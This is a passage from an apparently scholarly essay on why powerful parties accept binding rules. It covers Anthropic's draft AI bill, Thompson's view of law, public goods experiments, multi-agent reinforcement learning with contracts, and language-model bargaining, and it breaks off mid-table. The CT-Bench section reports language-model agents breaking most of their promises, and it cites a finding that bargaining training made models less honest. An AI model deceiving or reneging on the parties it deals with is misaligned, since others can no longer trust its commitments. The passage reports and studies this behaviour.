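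Voluntary measures are more informative, since they burden the company without binding its competitors. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators who had employee-like access. However, a company can withdraw such measures when they become inconvenient.

A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress complicates the public-interest explanation. Under the terms described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade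 a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audits. The draft bill would require the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim still thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as company security.

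These terms don't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, because easy audits would be cheap for every company. They look more like an attempt to limit enforcement against Anthropic itself. Hashim attributes this to the company's experience of being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Requiring a government to justify itself in court is also an ordinary protection against arbitrary power, so the court's role is easier to defend than the weak standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft left out some things the company would ultimately like to see in law.

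Spending records show how much the companies care about these laws, but not what they want the laws to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the political group Public First Action. In one congressional race, that group helped to fund a candidate whom an OpenAI-linked group opposed.

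A company's support for a rule would be better evidence if the rule were good for safety but bad for the company, because commercial interest would be hard put to explain that support. Anthropic could, for example, back audits by evaluators it neither chooses nor pays, or a speed limit on AI development that lets its rivals catch up.

### Thompson's reply

The historian E. P. Thompson agreed that the powerful make law to serve themselves, but argued that the law can also restrain them. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) examines England's Black Act of 1723, which made about fifty offences punishable by death in response to raids on deer parks and royal forests by men with blackened faces. Thompson thought the Whig government used the law to protect its supporters' property and power. Even so, he ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

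Thompson argued that rulers use law to persuade people that their power is legitimate, and he described England's rulers as "prisoners of their own rhetoric". If judges always decided in the rulers' favour, nobody would believe the law was fair, and it would no longer justify their power. Rulers therefore have to follow their own rules and sometimes lose in court.

Suppose that controlling a population costs a ruler 30 a year if people think the courts are a sham and 10 if they think the courts are fair. If the ruler defies a judgment, people permanently stop trusting the courts, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost savings of 20 a year are worth 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 180 today. The ruler will obey a judgment that costs 100 but defy one that costs 200. So Thompson's argument can explain real limits on power, but those limits may fail when the stakes are highest.

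Missouri's courts at first enforced a limit on slaveholders but later sided with them. From 1824, the state's highest court freed enslaved people whose owners had taken them to live on free soil. About 300 people in St Louis sued for their freedom before the Civil War, and many won. But in 1852, as the national conflict over slavery grew, the court abandoned its precedents and ruled against Dred Scott. Five years later, the US Supreme Court also ruled against him and held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

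In 1977, the legal historian Morton Horwitz objected to Thompson that equal legal rules can help preserve unequal wealth and power. Thompson's argument doesn't refute this, since a court can apply a law fairly even if the law itself favours the rich.

Public commitments may restrain companies in a similar way. Critics of Anthropic's draft judged it against the company's own reputation for safety, and within four days of the leak Anthropic promised to revise the part about state laws. This is a small example of what Thompson described, though promising to change a draft is much easier than obeying an unwelcome judgment.

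If Thompson is right, powerful parties should sometimes lose cases that matter to them, obey the judgment and leave the rule in place. If law merely serves them, they should lose only minor cases, or replace the judges and rewrite the rules after a serious defeat, as South Africa's National Party did in the 1950s by enlarging the Senate. The share of cases they win is poor evidence either way, because they can settle the ones they expect to lose and many weaker people can't afford to sue. A better test would be whether the same powerful party still obeys as the stakes rise, or as it depends less on public consent.

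## Experiments in which people choose whether to have rules

DuPont and the American slaveholders each had several reasons for backing the rules they did, and it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. In a laboratory, economists can set the payoffs and let people choose whether to have a rule. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma that can have more than two players. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything. But each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

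### Moving to a group that punishes

Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment he ran with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in groups of 12. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and a community without sanctions. Each player then received 20 units and decided how many to put into their community's fund, which grew by 60 per cent. Everyone then received another 20 units. Members of the community with sanctions could see what the others had contributed and spend these units on rewarding or punishing them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each unit spent on a reward gave the target 1. Everyone earned 40 units a round if nobody contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody used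 sanctions.

In the first round, only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions. They earned 38 on average, compared with 44 in the other community, because members punished free-riders heavily. But contributions in the community without sanctions soon collapsed. From the fifth round, people who contributed a lot under sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other community. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen sanctions, and they contributed more than 19 of their 20 units.

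A selfish player therefore had a reason to join, but self-interest doesn't easily explain why players punished, because the punisher paid for it while the whole community shared the benefit. About 15 per cent of the participants contributed heavily and punished free-riders as soon as they could, and their early losses made the community work. Most later arrivals copied them, and 63 per cent punished somebody immediately after joining.

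Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, at least 80 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and they contributed and earned more than the others. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were weaker, and only 64 per cent of the Oxford participants ended up under sanctions. In every laboratory, more than half chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance did not reappear.

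The main result is therefore solid, but it concerns people with equal power to punish. In a community of 12, a player who keeps 20 units instead of contributing them gains about 17. The other members can wipe out that gain by spending 6 units on punishment. If one player were strong enough to lose only 1 unit for each unit spent punishing them, the others would have to spend 18, and fewer might be willing to.

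### Refusing to let anyone stay outside

People in Gürerk's experiment could avoid punishment only by giving up their share of the punishing community's fund. A strong party might prefer to stay free of a rule and still benefit when others obey it. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave players that option. Groups of four played 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round, and in one version every point in the fund paid 0.4 to each of the four. Before contributing, the players said whether they would join a body that made its members contribute everything. Those who were willing then voted, and the body came into being only if all of them agreed. It cost its members 2 points in total. If outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are:

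| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three selfish players would gain by forming the body without the fourth, who would then do best. In practice, groups set up a body in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of those bodies included everyone. Groups formed one 23 per cent of the time when only three players were willing and 69 per cent of the time when all four were, rising to 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Average contributions were 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups that could not form a body.

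Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals largely to fairness, because people dislike earning less than a free-rider. But selfish players might have refused too. Players in groups without a body still contributed 4.2 points each on average and earned about 22.5, so refusing a three-member body meant that each of its members gave up less than 1 point. The same four people would also meet again in the next round.

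Whatever the motive, the refusals made staying out less attractive. At the average rates of agreement, a player whose three partners were willing to join could expect about 27 points by staying out and 29 by joining. By the last five rounds, joining was worth about 31. A party that wants to be the only one exempt from a rule may have to accept the rule if the others would rather have none than grant the exemption.

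This pressure works only on a party that needs the others' cooperation. Kosfeld and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty from which the United States withdrew in 2001. Australia's environment minister said at the time that he didn't expect the treaty to succeed without the Americans. Other countries brought it into force anyway, and the United States never ratified it.

Larger groups also find it harder to agree. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, found that attempts to form an institution were about 45 per cent more likely to fail as groups grew, even though individual preferences were similar. They attribute this to the voting rule and to people who had stayed out becoming more reluctant to change their minds.

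### Equal duties with unequal benefits

Players who differ may disagree about what an equal rule is. Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014), in *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, ran an experiment with 282 people in groups of three, who played 20 rounds. Each player had 20 units a round. In some groups, every unit in the fund paid 0.75 to two of the players but only 0.5 to the third. The players voted on a single binding rule, and any of them could veto it. Some groups voted on a rule that everyone contribute 20. Others voted on a rule that let the low-benefit player contribute only 8:

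| | Everyone contributes 20 | Low-benefit player contributes 8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-benefit players earn | 45 | 36 |
| Low-benefit player earns | 30 | 36 |
| High-benefit votes in favour | 96% | 90% |
| Low-benefit votes in favour | 60% | 94% |
| How often the rule passed | 56% | 77% |

The players cared more about equal earnings than equal duties. In groups whose members all benefited equally, the rule that everyone contribute 20 passed 87 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a rule that let one member contribute only 8.

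The low-benefit players' vetoes are better evidence of a taste for fairness than the refusals in Kosfeld's experiment, because these players were offered only one rule and couldn't get a better one by vetoing it. Gauthier wanted people to refuse unfair terms partly so that others would offer them fairer ones, a reason these players didn't have. But a veto cost them only about 3 units, or 8 euro cents, judging by the roughly 27 units a round that low-benefit players earned in groups that never voted on a rule.

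High-benefit players were willing to accept a rule that gave everyone 36, although equal duties would have given them 45. This is weak evidence about strong parties, because these players were hardly stronger than the others. Without a rule they earned about 29, only 2 more than the low-benefit players, so the rule still left them about 7 better off. A party that could get 40 on its own would have vetoed that rule.

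### How much inequality cooperation can survive

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies repeated public goods games in which players differ in how much money they have and in how much their contributions produce. Nobody votes on a rule in these games. Cooperation lasts only if each player would lose by ending it.

Suppose that A has 75 units a round, B has 25, and each unit they contribute becomes 1.6. If both contribute everything, they split 160 and get 80 each. If A keeps its money for one round, it gets 75 plus half of what B's contribution produces, or 95 in all. If B then stops contributing for good, A gets 75 in every later round. A therefore cooperates only if its discount factor is at least (95 − 80)/(95 − 75), or 0.75. The same calculation for other cases gives:

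| Money of A and B | A's and B's units become | Each gets if both contribute | Discount factor both need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 85 and 15 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | None is enough |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 0.37 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 0.23 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 72.5 | None is enough |

Inequality makes cooperation harder when the players are equally productive, and impossible once A has more than it could get by sharing. But if A is more productive, giving A more of the money makes cooperation easier. Hauser and colleagues likewise found that total welfare was highest when the more productive players had more money, and that cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had more. Nature Asia reports that online experiments with pairs of people supported the model.

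The equal split is part of the problem. When A has 85, both players would gain if A took 90 of the 160 and B took 70. So a strong party that rejects equal shares might still accept a rule that gives it a larger share.

### Theft and a state that prevents it

In these games, the most a player can do to reduce the others' money is to punish them or withhold a contribution. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, let players earn income by stealing. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose whether to be producers or predators. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators took what goods they could. In half of the sessions, an eleventh student acted as the state and set how much time every producer had to spend on defence.

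| | Predators | Time spent on defence | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals or defends | 0 | 0% | $6.00 |
| Prediction without a state | 7 | 70% | $0.60 for predators, $0.41 for producers |
| Prediction with a state | 0 | 80% | $1.20 |

Without a state, producers spent 56 per cent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and slightly more than seven of the ten students were predators. In one session, all ten chose to be predators in two rounds, so there was nothing to steal. With a state, producers spent 79 per cent of their time on defence, and on average fewer than one student was a predator. The students acting as the state sometimes lowered defence to 70 per cent, hoping the others would keep producing, but between four and eight of them turned to theft.

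The state in Duffy and Kim's experiment made almost everyone better off. But the student in charge always earned exactly what a producer earned and could not rob anyone, which removed the usual reason to fear a state. McGuire and Olson would expect a ruler with such a large stake in production to govern well. The experiment doesn't show what a ruler with a smaller stake would do.

The students also had no say in whether to have a state. Buchanan conjectured that people would unanimously agree to a contract against theft, and *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* (Powell and Wilson, 2008) created a laboratory state of nature to investigate this. Unanimity is hard to reach because a single successful thief can block the contract. With Duffy and Kim's payoffs, even a predator would vote for the state, because predators would earn $1.20 under it instead of $0.60, but a predator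 skilled enough to make $1.50 by stealing would vote against it.

People who can organize may still fail to create order. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups and pool their resources didn't increase cooperation, and may have made conflict worse. In *Competition or Collusion*, some participants played elites who could collect tribute from peasants. When their access to the peasants was limited, the elites fought one another much less and took more tribute. This resembles North, Wallis and Weingast's limited access orders, where sharing out privileges keeps elites at peace.

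### Rules that nobody can break

In Kosfeld's and Kube's experiments, the experimenter enforced whatever rule the players chose. Once a four-member body existed in Kosfeld's game, the computer put every member's 20 points into the fund. A member free to keep those points would have earned 43.5 instead of 31.5. Kosfeld and colleagues also tried a version in which members could disobey but were penalized if they did. Players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. Even in that version, no player could escape the penalty or abolish the body after it had formed.

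A real ruler has to consider whether others could enforce the rule and whether the ruler could overthrow it later. The players didn't have to consider either question, so they may have accepted limits more readily than a ruler would. The sums were also small, at about €24 for two hours in Kosfeld's experiment and about €16 for 80 minutes in Kube's. People who gave up a few cents to avoid an unfair deal might not do the same if it meant losing a year's income.

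## Reinforcement-learning agents with contracts and sanctions

People who vote on rules in a laboratory often give up money to avoid an unfair deal, so it is hard to tell what they would do out of self-interest alone. Reinforcement-learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They are closer to the selfish agents in the theory because their reward doesn't depend on fairness unless a researcher includes it.

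In one common method, an agent keeps an estimate of the total reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose its estimate for one action is 5. It tries the action, gets a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where its best action has an estimate of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action it tried now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the agent raises its estimate slightly, say to 5.14. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. When several agents learn in the same environment, each may treat the others as part of it. What worked for an agent earlier can then stop working because the others have changed.

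### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, but removing it lets the shooter collect apples alone.

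After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed a rival for longer. They fired less when apples were plentiful, much as Hume thought that people need no rules of property when everything is abundant. Agents with higher discount factors fought more, probably because the benefit of shooting a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also fought more, which Leibo and colleagues think is because aiming at an opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, where two wolves can get more reward by catching prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more, so whether greater ability made agents more aggressive or more cooperative depended on the game.

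Leibo and colleagues also checked whether Gathering was a dilemma by matching peaceful agents with aggressive ones and recording their scores. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. A game counts as a dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. They call games like Gathering sequential social dilemmas because cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves that the agents have to learn.

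### Contracts that the environment enforces

The agents in Gathering had no way to make an agreement. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds contracts. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions. In a game about pollution, for example, a contract could transfer reward to an agent for each piece of waste it clears. The other agents accept or refuse. If they accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

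A contract adds a transfer θᵢ(s, a) to agent i's reward when the agents take actions a in state s. The transfers always add up to zero, so the contract redistributes reward among the agents without changing the total.

Haupt and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward, assuming that every agent can see the full state of the game and that the agents can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that the agents never reach.

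The result follows from the proposer's selfishness. The others will accept any contract that gives them at least what they would get without one. The proposer keeps everything above that, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible, and it uses fines to stop anyone from deviating from the plan that achieves this. The theorem can fail if several agents can make proposals, according to an earlier version of the work, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022).

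Learning agents may not find the equilibrium that a theorem describes. An agent might refuse a good contract, for example, because it hasn't yet learned how to play under it. Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to reduce such problems and tested it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They report that contracts mitigated the dilemmas, and they show that a richer choice of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents can't see everything. The experiments support the claim that selfish learners can use binding contracts. However, the researchers decided in advance which kinds of contract the agents could propose, whereas language models can negotiate terms in words.

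### A contract between unequal players

Suppose that a strong and a weak player can each restrain themselves or grab what they can. The strong player's payoff comes first:

| | Weak restrains | Weak grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong restrains** | 6, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Strong grabs** | 8, 0 | 4, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without a contract they end up with 4 and 1, though both would prefer 6 and 3.

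A binding penalty of more than 2 for grabbing solves the problem, because neither player ever gains more than 2 by it. If each player has to pay the other 2.5 for grabbing, the payoffs become:

| | Weak restrains | Weak grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong restrains** | 6, 3 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| **Strong grabs** | 5.5, 2.5 | 4, 1 |

Each player now does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does. The fine is the same for both, and the strong player gains 2 by agreeing to it.

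But a selfish proposer can do better than this. Restraint raises the total from 5 to 9, and the proposer can claim the whole gain of 4 by adding a fixed payment to the contract:

| Contract | Strong gets | Weak gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Fine only | 6 | 3 |
| Strong proposes, and weak also pays 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Weak proposes, and strong also pays 2 | 4 | 5 |

The fine alone happens to give Nash's solution, in which both sides gain equally. The right to make the only proposal is worth 4 to either player, so the weak player can finish ahead if it has that right. In practice, a strong party may be able to insist on making the proposal.

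If mutual grabbing instead gave the strong player 8.5 and the weak player 0.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, the strong player would refuse the fine alone, because it would reduce its payoff from 8.5 to 6. It would accept if the weak player also transferred 2.5 to it, but that would leave the weak player with 0.5, the same as under mutual grabbing. Mutual grabbing and mutual restraint both produce a total of 9, so there is no gain for a contract to divide.

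If mutual grabbing gave the strong player 9.5 and the weak player 0.5, it would produce more total reward than restraint or any other outcome. The theorem would still hold, so a guarantee about total reward does not protect a weak agent when exploiting that agent maximizes the total.

### Learning to punish

Agents without contracts can still restrain one another if they learn to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with agents that collect berries of 24 colours, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats starts to earn it only 1 point. This delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the harm.

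Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Any agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then fire a punishing beam at it. A hit took 35 points from the offender and gave the punisher a net gain of 15. A punisher that hit an innocent agent lost 20. The taboo helped agents avoid the poison, since punishment came much sooner than the illness.

Köster and colleagues then gave some groups a second taboo, on a harmless berry. These groups learned to punish and obey faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. The pointless rule seems to have given agents more practice at both. The published account, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, similarly concludes that such rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

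The environment rewarded these agents for punishing, whereas people in Gürerk's experiment punished at their own expense. The reward might not be enough against a stronger offender. If the offender could retaliate and take 35 points, a punisher who expected to gain 15 would lose on average once the chance of retaliation rose above 43 per cent. The agents also gave up little by obeying the taboos, since other berries were plentiful. The berry experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule, but it doesn't test whether a strong agent would accept a rule that greatly reduced its own reward.

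Köster's agents got information about which acts were wrong from the environment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues designed agents to learn this from one another. All agents can see who punished whom and in what circumstances. Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the group would approve of what another agent is doing. Each agent also has a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproves of.

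Some patterns of punishment appear by chance early in training, and the agents then copy and strengthen them. In two games where agents were tempted to leave the work to others, this process reduced free-riding and raised the average reward. It also helped agents settle on the same way of cooperating when there were several. Hadfield and Weingast likewise argued that people need a shared standard before they can punish together. But a group of agents may not learn a good standard, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that some norms leave a group worse off than others would.

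The definition of approval could also favour the strong. The system records approval whenever an agent has a chance to punish another but doesn't. If agents learned not to punish a dangerous rival because it retaliated, the records would show a long series of approvals, and other agents might learn that the rival's conduct was acceptable. Public records help to restrain a strong agent only if some agents are willing to punish it.

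The built-in motive to punish also limits what we can learn from the experiment about self-interest. It gives agents a reason to punish, as a bounty does for Köster's agents, and it resembles the dislike of exploitation that Cason and Mui attributed to some people.

### One offer to unequal agents

More recent work often lets one party, the principal, set terms by offering payments, and the agents decide whether to work for that pay. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to find an equilibrium by improving each side's strategy in turn. While one side's strategy is fixed, the other has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In a game that lasts 100 steps, the method needs at most 101 rounds.

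Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, study a principal that must offer every agent the same share of what it produces, although some agents are more able than others. Suppose one agent would produce 10 and another 5, and that working costs each of them 2:

| Share paid | More able agent nets | Less able agent nets | Principal keeps |
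|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Refuses | 8 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 6 |

A greedy principal offers 40 per cent, which leaves the less able agent with no gain from working. If that agent could produce only 3, the principal would offer 20 per cent and forgo its work. Applying the same rule to everyone can therefore leave the weakest agents with no gain or exclude them.

Tłuczek and colleagues warn that a greedy principal may learn to offer contracts that agents barely accept. To prevent this, they change the principal's objective. In one version, they reward it for profit minus a penalty for unequal wealth, and they report that this produces fair outcomes without reducing overall performance. The result shows that equal terms can be compatible with efficiency, but the principal adopts them because the researchers reward it for fairness.

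Tłuczek and colleagues also give a more selfish reason for better pay: agents left with almost nothing have little incentive to explore and improve. Olson's stationary bandit leaves his subjects enough to keep producing for a similar reason. Even a greedy principal has to give its agents time to learn that they can refuse its offers. If it adapts too quickly, it will offer them nothing before they learn this, and the system collapses. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents.

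*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly a contract can divide the gains from cooperation. In a game called Cleanup, five agents harvest apples and up to five recruits clean up pollution, paid by a tax on the harvesters. In the best design found, the principal recruited five cleaners and set the tax at 4 per cent. The harvesters' return was 49.96, compared with 30.27 without cleaners, while the cleaners' return was 0.28. The contract only had to leave the cleaners with at least zero, so they got very little of the gain their work made possible.

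### Paying a stronger agent to hold back

A weaker party can also use a contract to pay a stronger one. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an agent that controls what happens in the environment and a principal that can influence the environment only by paying the agent. Neither knows at the start how the other will respond. The principal first experiments to learn which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses those payments to steer the agent.

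Helou proves that if the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough, the average loss per round compared with the best possible total reward shrinks toward zero. For example, if the total loss were 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

This might seem to help a party too weak to punish anyone. Suppose the weak player in the earlier example can't grab. If the strong player grabs, it gets 8 and the weak player gets 0. If it shows restraint, it gets 6 and the weak player gets 3. The weak player could offer 2.5 in return for restraint, which would leave the strong player with 8.5 and the weak player with 0.5, both better off than if the strong player grabbed.

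However, the strong player must be unable to take the 2.5 without keeping its side of the bargain. Hume's creatures hold their possessions only with the permission of the strong, so they have nothing of their own to offer. A simulation can protect the weak player's reward by giving no player an action that steals it. Outside a simulation, someone would have to enforce that protection.

### Who controls the enforcer

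Researchers usually build the enforcer into the environment. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* describes giving agents the "software infrastructure to precommit" to changes in their incentives. The environment's code transfers the reward that a contract requires, and in Köster's game it also marks offenders and rewards agents that punish them. None of these experiments lets a strong agent choose or disable the enforcer, so they do not address who can punish the strongest party.

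In the contract example, suppose the strong player proposes the deal in which the weak player pays it 2 in advance and both hold back. The strong player gets 8 by keeping the deal. If it can disable the enforcer at a cost of k and then grab while the weak player holds back, it gets 10 − k, so it breaks the deal if k is less than 2. A weak player that foresees this won't sign, and the strong player is left with 4.

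The strong player would thus gain by making the enforcer harder to disable before negotiations begin, just as a ruler who wants loans may gain from being easier to punish. An experiment could test this by letting strong agents choose whether to give up control of the enforcer. If the theory is right, they should learn to give it up when mutual grabbing yields them 4, but have no reason to when it yields them 8.5.

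## Language-model agents in unequal positions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from human writing, unlike the reinforcement-learning agents in those games. People in that writing often split things evenly and keep their promises. A strong model may therefore treat a weaker one well because it has calculated that doing so benefits it, or just because it is copying those habits.

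### A board game with a stronger player

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game for studying how models bargain when they need each other's help. Two copies of a model start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Two corners are green, and the remaining tiles are half red and half blue. Each step uses up a chip of the same colour as the tile. One player, Red, has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and the other, Blue, has 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Each model is instructed to be selfish and to cooperate only if it strictly benefits.

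On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. For example, if Red can finish in six steps and does so using only its own chips, it scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red instead uses a chip for one of Blue's steps, and Blue uses chips for two of Red's in return, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65.

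Wyse and colleagues focus on a version of the game in which players promise to pay for each other's later steps and can break the promise. The six models they tested broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94 per cent. On the 40 unequal boards, no model got both players a better score than they could have got without interacting.

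The models did somewhat better in a version where they swapped chips on the spot, with both players beating their solo scores on 20 per cent of the unequal boards. Swaps are easier to profit from because Red can take two blue chips for one red and score 5 points for each chip it keeps. When Blue can only use its chips to cover Red's steps, Red gains nothing unless its route crosses blue tiles.

### Who gained from contracts

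In other games, the players could spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract before the first move. There were three types:

| Contract | What the players agree on | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Who pays for which steps | A program moves the chips, and a player who can't pay scores 0 |
| Tiles, in plain language | Who pays for which steps | A judge model rereads the negotiation and decides whether it covers each move |
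| Points | How many points, up to 20, each player gives the other for finishing | A program moves the points at the end |

Both players finished in 79 per cent of games with programmed tile contracts and 60 per cent of games without contracts. On the unequal boards, the stronger player accepted these enforceable contracts, which raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's.

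Plain-language contracts could do harm. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 46 per cent of the time under these contracts, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. The players had usually agreed on too few tiles to finish, then turned down further deals because they already had a contract.

Points contracts were often one-sided. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player would receive points. In one game, a GPT-4.1 player that didn't need its partner opened by demanding 20 points and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers on unequal boards, its contracts promised it 7.4 points more than it gave, on average. How much the ultimatums themselves contributed is unclear, since Red may have used them where its position was strongest. Red also always spoke first, and it secured about 60 per cent of the negotiated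 points even when the players' positions were equal.

Enforcement could also benefit a player that cheated. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen model on boards where neither could finish alone. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With programmed tile contracts, which Qwen couldn't break, it averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Similarly, some rulers can borrow only if lenders can punish a default.

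### Fair or just unskilled

Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player, Red, gained little from tile contracts because models miss chances to exploit their position. To profit from a tile contract, Red has to plan a new route over blue tiles and get Blue to pay for them, whereas a points contract only requires Red to name a number. The same models, with the same selfish instructions, drove harder bargains over points, so limited skill explains the even tile contracts better than kindness does.

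Another result supports the same conclusion. As the stronger player, GPT-4.1 gained a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's chips and positions, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. A player that only wanted a fair deal would have had little reason to demand more after learning how badly its partner needed help.

Some models may still have been generous. The two Llama models often agreed to trades that brought them no benefit, despite their instructions. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 39 per cent for the other models, but a selfish negotiator can also appeal to fairness.

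If mildness comes from lack of skill, it should fade as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that the least capable models accept deals that leave them worse off about ten times as often as more capable ones. According to *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training models to get better deals made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When both sides trained together, the outcome favoured the seller and the total gain fell.

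The CT-Bench numbers are rough because Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board with each contract type. They ran GPT-4.1 five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. Much stronger models now exist, and one that can plan the new route might use tile contracts to its own advantage.

### Choosing sanctions, and the effect of reasoning

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a community with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk had done with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with the same payoffs, so each copy earned 40 a round if nobody contributed. The prompts didn't tell the models what to aim for.

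| Model | Chose sanctions | Contributed, out of 20 | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
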